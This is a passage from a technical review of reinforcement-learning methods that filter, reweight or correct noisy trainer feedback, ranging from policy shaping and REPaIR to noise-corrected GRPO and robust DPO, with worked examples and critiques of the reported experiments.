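Deep COACH (Preload), which was meant to show what the clean labels could do without a classifier, uses them poorly. In Cart Pole at 40% noise, its replay buffer eventually holds 50 clean labels and 1,000 noisy ones. An average minibatch of 256 then contains only about 12 clean labels, which raises the share of correct feedback from 60% to 62%. The classifier trains on the clean labels alone for 100 passes before it is given any noisy ones. Pretraining the policy in the same way would make the comparison much fairer.

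It's hard to predict how well such a policy would do. Cart Pole is simple enough that a weighted sum of the four state variables can decide which way to push, so a classifier might learn most of the task from 20 or 30 expert choices. But the fixed classifier with 25 clean states filtered no better than chance. In Li's thesis, an agent that kept only the labels matching the classifier's prediction also did worse than one that ranked them by loss, which suggests that the predictions were often wrong. A policy that followed such a classifier's predictions would probably have been poor. A classifier that had finished online training might do much better, but some of the improvement would come from the noisy labels.

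The Lunar Lander results are the best evidence that the method's success didn't depend on the clean set alone. All three versions of the method had the same 150 clean states, but two failed, so the way the agent used the noisy feedback must have mattered. This doesn't show that the successful version was better than imitation, because relabelling also makes the policy's training data agree more closely with the classifier.

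Another baseline that would be easy to run is Deep COACH with early stopping. If Deep COACH unlearns because it replays stored errors, as suggested earlier, part of the filter's apparent advantage comes from comparing it with an agent that trained for too long.

### Conditions that helped the filter

Several features of the experiments made the classifier's job easier than it would be with a human trainer:

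- **The experiments met the method's assumptions.** The errors were symmetric, and the algorithm used the true noise rate to decide how many labels to keep.
- **The clean labels and the trainer's correct labels came from the same expert.** They therefore agreed completely about what counts as a good action. If one person makes the clean set and another trains the agent, the classifier may treat a reasonable difference of opinion as an error.
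- **The Door Key agent reused part of the expert.** According to Li's thesis, the expert's image-processing layers turned each picture of the room into five numbers for the agent. These layers had already learned what matters in the task.

The Door Key shortcut probably helps the filter more than the baselines, though the comparison with Deep COACH isn't necessarily unfair, since the baselines could use the same five numbers. Twelve labelled states might be enough to train a useful classifier on five well-chosen numbers, but they would almost certainly be too few to train one on raw images. The result therefore doesn't show that 12 clean states are enough for a new visual task with no expert.

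The published results also leave some uncertainty about the size of the effects. Li and colleagues present the returns as learning curves and summarise them as "outperform" or "fail". They write that the full method was always significantly better than the alternatives, but they don't name the statistical test. Each condition had ten runs and some learning curves were very unstable, so a table of final returns with confidence intervals would be more informative.

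The label budget for Lunar Lander is also unclear. Li's thesis gives 2,000 labels for the experiments on Deep COACH without a filter, but its table of settings and the later paper both list 5,000. If the filtered agents had only 2,000, their noisy feedback was worth about 320 clean labels at 30% noise and 80 at 40%, so the 600 labels in the clean set would have been even more important. Li states that the baselines always had the same budget as the method, so the discrepancy probably doesn't affect which performed better.

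### Later tests of the method

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of CANDERE-COACH or a trial of it with human trainers. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* cites CANDERE-COACH as a way to filter unreliable feedback, but takes a different approach and doesn't compare the two.

Two of the method's three developers returned to noisy feedback in 2026, in a study of preference labels with structured errors. In that study, Li and colleagues tested a different filter, RIME, which was designed for preferences. The 2024 paper listed a human study as a next step, and the 2026 paper still lists user studies as future work.

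## How can a system judge a trainer without trusted labels?

CANDERE-COACH needs a clean set and an estimate of the noise rate. A system that has neither cannot judge the trainer from the labels alone, according to Everitt and colleagues' theorem. Each method below therefore supplements the labels with an assumed accuracy, the task's own reward, feedback from other people, or the expectation that similar situations deserve similar answers.

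### Assuming how often the trainer is right

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues treat each "right" or "wrong" as a statement about which action is best, and assume that every such statement is correct with the same probability, C. Under symmetric noise, C is 1 - p. Let D be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals that an action has received in a state. The probability that the action is right is then

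C^D / (C^D + (1 - C)^D)

Before any feedback, the action is as likely to be right as wrong. By Bayes' rule, each approval multiplies the odds that it is right by C/(1 - C), and each disapproval divides them by the same amount.

Suppose a push in Cart Pole has two more approvals than disapprovals. If the trainer's accuracy C is 0.8, the probability that the push is right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. If C is 0.6, it is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69. A system that assumes 0.8 when the truth is 0.6 will therefore estimate a 6% error rate on such pushes when the actual rate is 31%. Reaching 94% with the less accurate trainer would require seven more approvals than disapprovals (D = 7), which takes about 35 labels on a good push, compared with three or four for the more accurate trainer.

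Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, combines the trainer's feedback with the environment's reward. A second learner uses the reward to estimate how likely each action is to be best, and Advise multiplies these probabilities by those from the feedback. Suppose the reward learner gives pushing right a 30% chance of being best, and the trainer's feedback has D = 2 for pushing right and no labels for pushing left. With an assumed trainer accuracy of C = 0.8, the agent pushes right 87% of the time. With C = 0.6, the feedback counts for less, and the agent pushes right 49% of the time.

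#### How Advise did in simulation

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger. A person had worked out the best action in every state, and a program used those answers to give feedback. Since Advise assumes only one best action per state, the experimenters slightly lowered the game's reward for any others.

With perfect feedback on every action, Advise scored higher than methods that turn feedback into bonuses and penalties, whose sizes had been tuned for perfect feedback. Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, where 0 matches a learner with no feedback and 1 is the maximum possible score. The best alternative scored 0.58 and 0.16.

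Noise made the comparison less one-sided. When the trainer labelled half of the actions and got 20% of those labels wrong, Advise still led in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but lost in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25). When 45% of labels were wrong, Advise scored about 0 in both games, while one rival fell to -2.87 in Pac-Man. (The paper's table seems to have swapped the settings for two conditions, but its column headings and text support this reading.) A score near 0 is about as good as one could hope for at that noise level, because by the (1 - 2p)² rule the labels are worth 1% of clean ones. Advise gave them correspondingly little influence.

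C also has a practical advantage over the size of a bonus because it describes the trainer and doesn't depend on the task. In a larger Frogger with 33,360 labelled states, Advise still helped without retuning, while the other methods made almost no difference.

#### What happens when C is wrong

Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with incorrect values of C. The true value was 0.8, and the trainer labelled half of the actions. Assuming 0.55 made the feedback almost useless. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but they warn that it can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare. Taken literally, C = 1 means that a single mistaken "wrong" label rules an action out. The agent then stops taking that action, so the trainer never gets a chance to correct the mistake.

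Human feedback is also less regular than the simulated trainer's. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 volunteers to judge recorded moves in Pac-Man. They set C to 0.7 for everyone, then trained an agent on the game's reward and this fixed feedback. The table shows the agent's average score over 1,000 games on two boards.

| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
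|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Scripted trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

People's feedback helped even with only a rough guess at C. It helped more than feedback from the scripted trainer, which followed one winning strategy and marked down moves that belonged to others. But the agent also had the game's reward, and would eventually have learned these boards without any feedback.

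The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. Cederborg and colleagues note that a person who misjudges an action in a particular state once may well do so again. The Cart Pole trainer described earlier gives the wrong label 70% of the time when the agent makes a useful push towards the edge. Ten typical labels for that push would be three approvals and seven disapprovals, so D = -4. With C = 0.8, Advise would give this good push a 0.4% chance of being right, and further feedback would lower it.

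Counting also requires the agent to return to exactly the same state, which rarely happens when positions and speeds vary continuously. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the counts with a neural network that treats an action's true correctness as a hidden variable behind the noisy labels. The network can use labels from one state to judge actions in nearby states, but it still needs an assumption about how the labels go wrong. In simulations, this method matched or beat the alternatives on average over several settings.

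### Working out what silence means

Advise ignores actions that receive no feedback, which would be about 30% of all actions in Cederborg and colleagues' experiment. Loftin and colleagues' algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), can also use silence if it has a model of when the trainer tends to stay silent.

SABL starts by treating every action in a state as equally likely to be correct. After each response, including silence, it multiplies each action's probability by how likely that response would be if that action were correct, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

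In the dog-and-rat game, suppose the dog runs left and the trainer does nothing. The dog can run in four directions, so left starts at 25%. For the reward-focused trainer described earlier, silence has a probability of about 0.17 after a right action and 0.83 after a wrong one. The new probability for left is

0.17 / (0.17 + 3 × 0.83) ≈ 0.06

Suppose the algorithm wrongly assumes that she mostly punishes mistakes and stays silent when satisfied. The two probabilities swap, and its estimate for left rises to about 62%. The algorithm then treats her silence as strong evidence for the action, when it is actually strong evidence against it.

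An extended version, I-SABL, infers the trainer's habits during training. Explicit feedback soon shows which actions are right in some states, and the algorithm can then check whether the trainer tends to stay silent after right or wrong actions there. It alternates between estimating the trainer's habits and estimating the correct actions until the answer stops changing. In each state, it picks the action with the highest value of

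α × (approvals - disapprovals) + β × (silences)

The first part uses the same count, D, as policy shaping. The weight β is positive if silence usually follows right actions, negative if it usually follows wrong ones, and zero if it is uninformative.

Loftin and colleagues tested this with some of their volunteers. The agent learned the correct action for all 12 rat positions in 50% of sessions with I-SABL, compared with 23% for a version of SABL that ignored silence. Most of those sessions were reward-focused, so silence was more informative than it would be from people who respond to nearly everything.

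In a simulated grid world with a reward-focused trainer, I-SABL took 69 steps on average to identify the intended behaviour. SABL took 153 when it ignored silence and 65 when the experimenters gave it the trainer's strategy, so inferring the strategy, as I-SABL does, added only about four steps. When they gave SABL the opposite strategy, it failed in most runs.

Telling trainers what silence will mean doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Cederborg and colleagues told half of their volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. Their feedback then became less useful, with scores of 447 and 371 on the two boards. This may be because the researchers also told them to approve a move only when they were sure it was the best.

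I-SABL infers when a trainer responds but not how often she is wrong. Loftin and colleagues supplied the error rate in advance, so the method still depends on a number like C. It also assumes that the trainer's habits stay fixed, but some participants' habits changed.

### Checking feedback against the task's reward

Some tasks have a reward that is trustworthy but too sparse to learn from quickly. For example, a robot may be able to detect whether it has grasped a cup, but not whether each movement brought it closer to doing so. A trainer's frequent feedback can guide learning between rewards, and the system can use the occasional reward to detect bad feedback.

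REPaIR ("Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources") works this way. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, record the highest total reward of any episode in which the agent took action a in state s. Call this R(s, a), and let R_min and R_max be the lowest and highest of these records over all states and actions. The trust in an approval is

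t = (R(s, a) - R_min) / (R_max - R_min)

and the trust in a disapproval is 1 - t. If the trust is at or above an upper threshold, REPaIR keeps the label. At or below a lower threshold, it reverses the label, and in between it discards it.

Using the best episode instead of the average makes sense early in training, when even a good action is usually followed by failure because the agent makes mistakes afterward. One successful episode shows that the action at least didn't prevent success.

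#### A sorting task as an example

In the simulated test, an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then declare that it had finished. It got +100 for finishing correctly, -10 for finishing at the wrong time and -1 for every other action. The best possible total was 94, from six placements and a correct finish.

Suppose the records range from -26 to 94. The agent finishes after two placements, for a total of -12, and the trainer approves. The trust in that approval is (-12 + 26)/120 ≈ 0.12. This falls between the thresholds that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used for policy shaping, 0.05 and 0.35, so REPaIR discards the approval. A disapproval would have a trust of 0.88, so REPaIR would keep it.

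The formula does worse with actions that are wasteful but harmless. Suppose the bins are already correct and the agent adds a seventh object. It can remove the object and finish with 92, so an approval of the extra placement has a trust of about 0.98. A disapproval, which is the correct label, has a trust of 0.02, and REPaIR reverses it.

#### The simulation results

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues added REPaIR to policy shaping and to two methods that combine TAMER with learning from reward, TAMER-P and TAMER-W. TAMER-P sometimes chooses the action from the predicted feedback alone. TAMER-W adds the predicted feedback to the value that the reward learner gives each action.

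All three have a setting for how much to trust the trainer. The experimenters fixed this setting at 0.8 when they used REPaIR and tried ten values when they didn't. They also varied the share of states in which the feedback was correct. The table shows how many of the ten versions without REPaIR did significantly worse than the version with it, followed by how many did significantly better.

| States with correct feedback | TAMER-P | TAMER-W | Policy shaping |
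|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 worse, 2 better | 7 worse, 2 better | 5 worse, 4 better |
| 20% | 7 worse, 2 better | 7 worse, 1 better | 6 worse, 0 better |
| 40% | 8 worse, 0 better | 10 worse, 0 better | 10 worse, 0 better |
| 60% | 0 worse, 4 better | 3 worse, 4 better | 5 worse, 3 better |
| 80% | 0 worse, 4 better | 3 worse, 3 better | 5 worse, 2 better |
| 100% | 3 worse, 5 better | 1 worse, 6 better | 6 worse, 3 better |

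REPaIR's clearest gains came when the feedback was wrong in more than half of the states. Most human trainers are probably more accurate than that. When the feedback was correct in 60% or 80% of the states, REPaIR did not significantly improve on TAMER-P at any setting.

With perfect feedback, REPaIR did worse than half of the TAMER-P settings and 60% of the TAMER-W settings. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff for protection against bad feedback. Reversed labels, like the one in the sorting example, could be one cause, at least for TAMER-P, whose lower threshold was also 0.05. TAMER-W's lower threshold was 0, so such a label would have been lost instead of reversed.

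The policy-shaping column looks better than it should because five of the ten settings had C below 0.5, which makes the algorithm treat the trainer as wrong more often than right. A user who expected a reasonably competent trainer would never choose one of those settings, and they are easy to beat when the feedback is mostly correct.

The comparison is a useful test because the errors were tied to particular states. A single value of C can't describe a trainer who is right in 60% of states and wrong in the rest, but REPaIR can keep her labels in some states and reverse them in others.

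#### The robot trial

In a trial on a physical robot, the trainer was a camera system that located a cup on a table. It gave positive feedback when the robot's gripper moved closer to the cup and negative feedback otherwise. The arm hid the cup completely in 25% of positions and partly in another 12.5%, so the feedback tended to fail in the same positions. A sensor in the gripper provided the reliable reward.

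Policy shaping with REPaIR accumulated an average score of 1,788 over 40 attempts. Without REPaIR, it scored 1,680 with C = 0.8 and 1,027 with C = 0.2. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues ran each version only five times, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The trial shows that REPaIR can run on a real robot, but it is very weak evidence that REPaIR improves learning there.

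Even in simulation, REPaIR can only judge feedback once the agent has had some successes to compare with its failures. Until then, the trust values mostly reflect which failures were slightly less bad. It also stores a separate record for every state and action, so it can't judge feedback on situations the agent hasn't met. Finally, it needs a trustworthy reward, so people who turned to human feedback because they had no such reward can't use it.

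### Adding consistency and hesitation

Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, adapted REPaIR's idea to action advice. Their algorithm also keeps a separate trust value for each state and piece of advice. It uses the lowest of three scores:

- **Consistency.** The algorithm looks at up to ten recent pieces of advice for the same state. If eight of them recommend the same action, that action scores (0.8 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. An action that makes up half of the advice or less scores 0.
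- **Results.** This is REPaIR's formula for an approval, based on the best episode in which the person gave that advice.
- **Hesitation.** Slow answers and a lot of facial movement lower the score, since they may mean that the person is unsure.

Because the system takes the lowest score, any one warning sign is enough to reduce trust. The agent may then reject the advice and follow what it has learned from reward.

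Scherf and colleagues first tried this in a small simulated grid where the advice was wrong in only one state. When the wrong advice varied, the agent could use consistency and results together to learn faster than a baseline that gradually trusted all advice less. But when the trainer gave the same wrong advice every time, the agent did no better than the baseline (p = 0.605), and both learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

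Adding a simulated hesitation signal solved the problem, but the experimenters had set that signal to be 95% accurate. When half of the wrong advice came with signs of confidence, learning was again slower than with no advice.

They then studied 28 people who advised a robot arm on sorting objects into boxes. The correct box depended on weight, which only the robot could sense, but the objects and boxes had matching colours, so people sorted by colour. Their advice about reaching for and grasping objects was still useful, so a single level of trust would have been either too high for the sorting or too low for everything else. When Scherf and colleagues replayed the advice to their algorithm, which judged it only by its consistency and results, the algorithm learned significantly faster than the baseline.

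Hesitation is an unreliable sign of error. When participants got no feedback on the results, they chose a box slightly faster than they gave other advice (medians of 1.60 and 1.81 seconds), even though many of those choices were wrong. In a later task, where they knew that weight mattered, their median time was 2.56 seconds for unfamiliar objects and 1.17 seconds for familiar ones. Response time seems to reveal whether people know they are unsure, but it can't reveal mistakes they make with confidence.

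Facial movement was even less useful. It didn't clearly separate certain from uncertain advice, and the experimenters had to exclude seven participants because their beards interfered with the measurements.

### Comparing several trainers

If several people judge the same actions, their agreement can reveal how accurate each of them is, even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose trainer i gives the correct label with probability C_i, and the trainers make their mistakes independently. Write a_i for 2C_i - 1, which is 1 for a perfect trainer and 0 for one who guesses. Two trainers then agree with probability

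(1 + a₁a₂) / 2

Say that three trainers label the same pushes. The first two agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%. From these rates, a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.16 and a₂a₃ = 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives

a₁² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

So a₁ is 0.8, and the first trainer is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 60% for the third.

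Two trainers aren't enough, because their agreement gives only the product a₁a₂. Even with three, a₁ could be -0.8 instead of 0.8, in which case all three trainers would be wrong more often than right but would agree exactly as often. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that knowing one person is better than chance settles the sign. Establishing that is much easier than measuring a noise rate or collecting a clean set of labels.

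#### Why weighting beats a simple majority

A majority vote of these three trainers would be right about 88% of the time, which is worse than the first trainer alone. A better method weights each label by ln(C/(1 - C)), the logarithm of the odds in the policy-shaping formula. The weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41, so the first trainer's label outweighs the other two combined.

Dawid and Skene's algorithm from the 1970s is the standard way to estimate accuracies and labels together. It starts with a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each person makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Because it estimates errors separately for each correct label, it can also handle lenient trainers.

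Ibrahim and colleagues report its results on three datasets that Mechanical Turk workers had labelled. None of them involved feedback to a learning agent.

| Dataset | Items | Workers | Errors with majority vote | Errors with estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| Recognizing Textual Entailment | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| Text Retrieval Conference | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |

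The improvement is large for Bluebird and modest for the others. The algorithm can also settle on a poor answer if it starts from a poor guess.

In interactive training, this kind of comparison takes many labels because several people have to judge the same actions. With three trainers, 1,000 labels cover only about 333 actions. That is barely enough to distinguish 56% agreement from the 50% expected from guessing, since the margin of error is more than five percentage points. With 100 shared actions, it would be about ten points. Once the system has identified the better trainers, though, it may not need the others to keep labelling.

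#### Shared mistakes

The method fails when trainers make the same mistakes. Suppose three Cart Pole trainers mark every push towards the edge as bad, but 20% of the actions they judge are useful pushes of this kind. They judge all other actions correctly. Because they always agree, the calculation puts their accuracy at 100%, when it is really 80%. A fourth trainer who is right every time agrees with the others on 80% of actions, so the calculation puts her accuracy at 80% and gives her less weight than anyone else.

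This danger is realistic because people often share the same intuitions about how a task works. Most of Scherf and colleagues' participants could have made the same mistake about the coloured boxes, and adding participants wouldn't have corrected it.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe a partial remedy that groups people whose answers are unusually similar and treats each group as a single noisy source. It improved accuracy in a simulation with 80 labellers in four groups. The method needs enough groups to compare and at least some people outside the group making the mistake.

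Other models in their review add a difficulty score for each item, so that a mistake on a hard case counts less against a labeller. Such a model would suit a trainer who struggles only when the pole is nearly upright, but it also has to estimate the difficulty of every item. Scherf and colleagues point out that existing methods for learning from several teachers don't account for a teacher who is unreliable only in certain states.

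### Looking for contradictions

A system can also check a single trainer's labels against each other. If the trainer approves a push and later disapproves of the same push in nearly the same state, at least one of the labels is probably wrong. Li's thesis uses such contradictions to estimate the noise rate that the feedback filter needs.

The method first finds pairs of similar states, meaning states closer together than a chosen distance. It then counts how often the trainer approved an action in one state and disapproved of it in the other. It can also count approvals of different actions in the two states, but Li treats this as optional because such approvals contradict each other only if each state has a single best action.

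As the thesis's text describes it, the method then sorts the labels into bins by how many conflicts each is involved in, and takes the share of labels in the bin with the most conflicts as the noise rate. The pseudocode instead returns the share in the first bin, which would normally hold the labels with the fewest conflicts. Anyone reproducing the method would have to find out which version produced the results.

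Li tested it in Cart Pole with symmetric noise and a scripted trainer. The second column below is a separate calculation, 2p(1 - p), of how often two labels for the same action would disagree if their errors were independent.

| True noise rate | Expected disagreement | Estimate from 500 labels | Estimate from 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| 20% | 32% | 14.6% | 23.5% |
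| 30% | 42% | 21.8% | 32.4% |
| 40% | 48% | 28.4% | 38.2% |

With 5,000 labels, the average estimate was within four percentage points of the truth. But that is five times the feedback budget in the Cart Pole experiments. With 500 labels, the estimates were too low at every noise rate, by almost 12 points at the highest rate.

High noise rates are hard to distinguish from one another by counting a trainer's contradictions. Going from 10% to 20% noise raises the expected disagreement by 14 percentage points, while going from 30% to 40% raises it by only six. A trainer with 60% noise would contradict herself as often as one with 40%.

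The low estimates might not ruin the filter, because underestimating the noise rate harms it less than overestimating does. But Li ran the filtering experiments with the true noise rate, so the results don't show how well the estimator and the filter work together. The filter would also still need its clean set, because the estimator supplies only the noise rate.

The choice of distance is another source of error. Near the point where the correct push changes from left to right, two almost identical states can require opposite pushes, so a perfect trainer will appear to contradict herself. This may explain why the larger dataset gave an estimate of 14% when the true rate was 10%. Running the method on error-free labels would show how many conflicts arise this way, but Li's tables start at a 10% error rate. In Lunar Lander, which has eight state variables instead of four, close neighbours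 would be rarer, so the method would probably need even more labels.

Contradictions in a human trainer's feedback don't reliably indicate errors. A trainer who raises her standards as the agent improves often contradicts herself without making any mistakes. The method also can't detect an error that a trainer makes consistently, such as always scolding the agent for the useful push towards the edge.

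## Can the learning update be corrected instead of the labels?

An agent can also learn from noisy feedback without deciding which labels are wrong. If it knows how often the trainer errs in each direction, it can keep every label and rescale them so that the errors cancel out on average.

### A label that is right on average

Suppose, as before, that a trainer approves a share a of bad actions and disapproves of a share b of good ones. Her average label is (1 - a - b)·f + (a - b), where f is the correct label. Solving for f gives the corrected label:

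corrected label = (reported label - (a - b)) / (1 - a - b)

This averages +1 after a good action and -1 after a bad one. It fails only when a + b = 1, because the labels then carry no information.

With symmetric noise at 40%, a and b are both 0.4, so the divisor is 0.2 and the reported labels become +5 and -5. After a good action, the agent receives +5 with probability 0.6 and -5 with probability 0.4, for an average of 3 - 2 = +1. The variance is 25 - 1 = 24, compared with 0.96 for the uncorrected labels.

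In a plain COACH update, multiplying each label by five has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by five, because the update is the label times a gradient. In the one-parameter Cart Pole example, a single +5 for pushing right raises the probability of that push from 0.50 to 0.92, and a mistaken -5 lowers it to 0.08. The correction increases the signal and the scatter by the same factor, so 1,000 labels are still worth about 40 clean ones, and it can't replace a filter when feedback is scarce.

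The correction is more useful when the trainer's mistakes are mostly of one kind. The very lenient trainer from earlier approves 60% of bad pushes, so a bad push gets +0.2 on average and the agent can get stuck on it. With a = 0.6 and b = 0, her +1 stays at +1 and her -1 becomes -4. The bad push now averages 0.6 × 1 - 0.4 × 4 = -1, and the agent moves away from it. A higher learning rate wouldn't have this effect, because the average would still be positive.

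When several trainers share the work, the correction gives the worst trainer the most influence. It turns a careful trainer's labels (10% noise) into ±1.25 and a careless one's (40% noise) into ±5. Dividing each corrected label by its variance reverses this, and the labels become about ±2.2 and ±0.2.

### Measuring the errors with a confusion matrix

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted the correction from supervised learning. They describe the errors with a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probabilities that each true reward level is observed as each other level. With two levels, the only error rates in it are a and b. With more, they compute the corrected rewards by multiplying the list of reward values by the inverse of the matrix.

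They prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q(s, a) from rewards, still converges to the best policy when it learns from corrected rewards. Their upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/(1 - a - b)². Under symmetric noise, this factor is the 1/(1 - 2p)² from earlier.

These agents learned from the environment's reward, not from a person. In Cart Pole, the experimenters randomly changed some of the +1 rewards to -1. The table shows the average scores of dueling DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning. The maximum score was 200.

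| Noise level | Uncorrected | Corrected with the true rate | Corrected with an estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 187.8 | 181.4 | 185.6 |
| 30% | 168.6 | 198.7 | 200.0 |
| 70% | 11.8 | 195.2 | 191.3 |

The collapse at 70% makes sense because the average reward is then 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4 per step, so the agent does best by dropping the pole as soon as it can. An offset that would cancel in COACH changes the best policy here, because the agent's behaviour determines how many rewards it receives.

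Wang and colleagues estimate the noise rates by collecting repeated rewards for the same state and action, treating the majority as the truth, and counting the rewards that differ from it. This requires many visits to each pair and a true reward that doesn't change between visits. It's unclear why the method worked at 70% noise, where the majority should usually be wrong.

They also report an 80.8% improvement on five Atari games at 30% noise with estimated rates. That figure matches the rise in the games' combined score, and Carnival alone accounts for about 70% of that rise. The Phoenix score barely changed, and the Seaquest score fell from 409 to 262.

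### Peer loss: a correction without error rates

*Peer loss*, which Liu and Guo introduced for classifiers in 2020, doesn't require estimating the noise rates. It subtracts the classifier's loss on a randomly mismatched pair, made of one example's input and another's label, from its loss on an ordinary example. A classifier that predicts approval for every input matches the mismatched labels as often as the original ones, so the two losses cancel on average.

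Wang, Guo and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* by subtracting a randomly chosen reward from each reward. If half of the pushes are good, the very lenient trainer's average label is 0.6, so a good push gets 1 - 0.6 = +0.4 on average and a bad one gets 0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4. Both signs are now right, without anyone having measured her leniency. But if the agent always makes the bad push, it gets 0.2 - 0.2 = 0 on average, so the updates don't steer it away from that push.

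Under symmetric noise there may be no offset to remove, and the peer reward's random subtraction adds variance. Results in Cart Pole under this noise were mixed. At 40% noise, the peer reward scored 191.8, uncorrected rewards 185.5 and the confusion-matrix correction 179.2. At 30%, the confusion-matrix correction did best, with 192.2 against 174.1 for the peer reward. The correct reward scored about 195, so noise did little lasting damage in this test and left little room for improvement.

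The method also replaces the error rates with another setting, the fraction of the random reward to subtract. This fraction is 1 in the proof but was only 0.2 in the experiments. At 10% noise, the agent learned faster than one trained on the correct reward, so some of the benefit must come from something other than removing noise.

### Automatic checkers for language models

Most recent work on these corrections replaces the human trainer with a program that checks a language model's answers. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question and scores each answer 1 or 0. It then subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction cancels any constant offset, much as peer reward does, and the division cancels any rescaling, so corrected scores produce the same update as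 uncorrected ones.

El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, point this out and propose dividing instead by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without noise. In one test on school maths problems, they accepted 20% of a small model's wrong answers and rejected 10% of its right ones. The model's final accuracy was 75.7% with no correction, 75.4% with only the scores corrected, and 77.9% with both the scores and the standard deviation corrected. With perfect scores, it was 78.4%.

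A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the correction multiplies the reward part of the update by 1/(1 - a - b). The algorithm also penalises the model for drifting from its starting version. Without the correction, noise shrinks the reward but not the penalty, so training settles closer to the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this lowers the final accuracy. Rad and colleagues found that noise only slows learning. However, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, that this result holds when there is no penalty.

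El Mansouri and colleagues then used existing reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, as the checkers. To measure the error rates, they corrupted half of the correct answers in a fifth of the dataset. The error rates in the table are therefore partly based on artificial mistakes, and a reward model may score a language model's own mistakes differently.

| Reward model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Qwen3-0.6B accuracy, uncorrected → corrected | Llama-3.2-1B accuracy, uncorrected → corrected |
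|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (maths) | 21.6% | 32.4% | 72.6% → 74.9% | 64.0% → 68.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (maths) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 70.9% → 73.2% | 52.5% → 59.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 53% | 23.1% | 9.0% → 10.5% | 8.6% → 8.7% |

The gains are consistent, but they may not come from correcting noise. With one pair of rates for the whole dataset, the correction only multiplies the reward's weight, by 1.7 for AceMath. A weaker penalty might have had the same effect. In the tests with artificial noise, the corrected Llama model reached 70.6% at a low noise level, compared with only 65.7% for the same model trained on perfect scores. This suggests that the original settings limited learning. Gupta and Joshi also note that restoring a standard limit on update size, which these experiments left out, raised the uncorrected result by about six points. A fairer test would tune the settings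 for the uncorrected runs too.

#### A judge that looks at the screen

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* applies the correction to agents that operate a desktop by clicking and typing. A vision-language model judges from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent finished the task. To estimate the model's error rates, the researchers set aside a third of the 7,560 tasks and labelled them with the true outcomes. The published figures for Linux imply that the model missed about 52% of successes and accepted about 25% of failures. With those error rates, the correction assigns a reward of +3.3 to a verdict of "done" and -1.1 to "not done".

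| Benchmark | Success before training | After training on raw verdicts | After training on corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The correction added 5.1 percentage points on average when the researchers trained a separate agent for each operating system, but only 1.6 points when one agent covered all three. The researchers acknowledge that their training algorithm is unaffected, in expectation, by this kind of shift and rescaling, so the gain may come from practical effects such as larger updates. The results table has no margins of error, so differences of one or two points are hard to interpret.

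### Correcting the loss on preference labels

For preference labels, researchers usually correct the loss instead of the reward. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers without first fitting a reward function. Let m measure how much training has increased the model's preference for the reported winner over the loser. The DPO loss is ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e^(-m)), which falls as m grows.

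*Robust DPO*, a 2024 method by Chowdhury and colleagues, assumes symmetric noise at a known rate p and replaces this loss with

robust loss = ((1 - p)·ℓ(m) - p·ℓ(-m)) / (1 - 2p)

Suppose p is 0.4 and the model favours the better answer by m = 2. The robust loss is -3.87 if the label is right and 6.13 if it is wrong. The average is 0.6 × (-3.87) + 0.4 × 6.13 ≈ 0.13, which is the ordinary loss on the correct label.

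The formula simplifies to ℓ(m) - p·m/(1 - 2p), or ℓ(m) - 2m at 40% noise. The model can lower this loss without limit by becoming more confident in the reported winner, even when the label is wrong. Right and wrong labels for the same pair would offset each other, but this can't happen when each pair has only one label.

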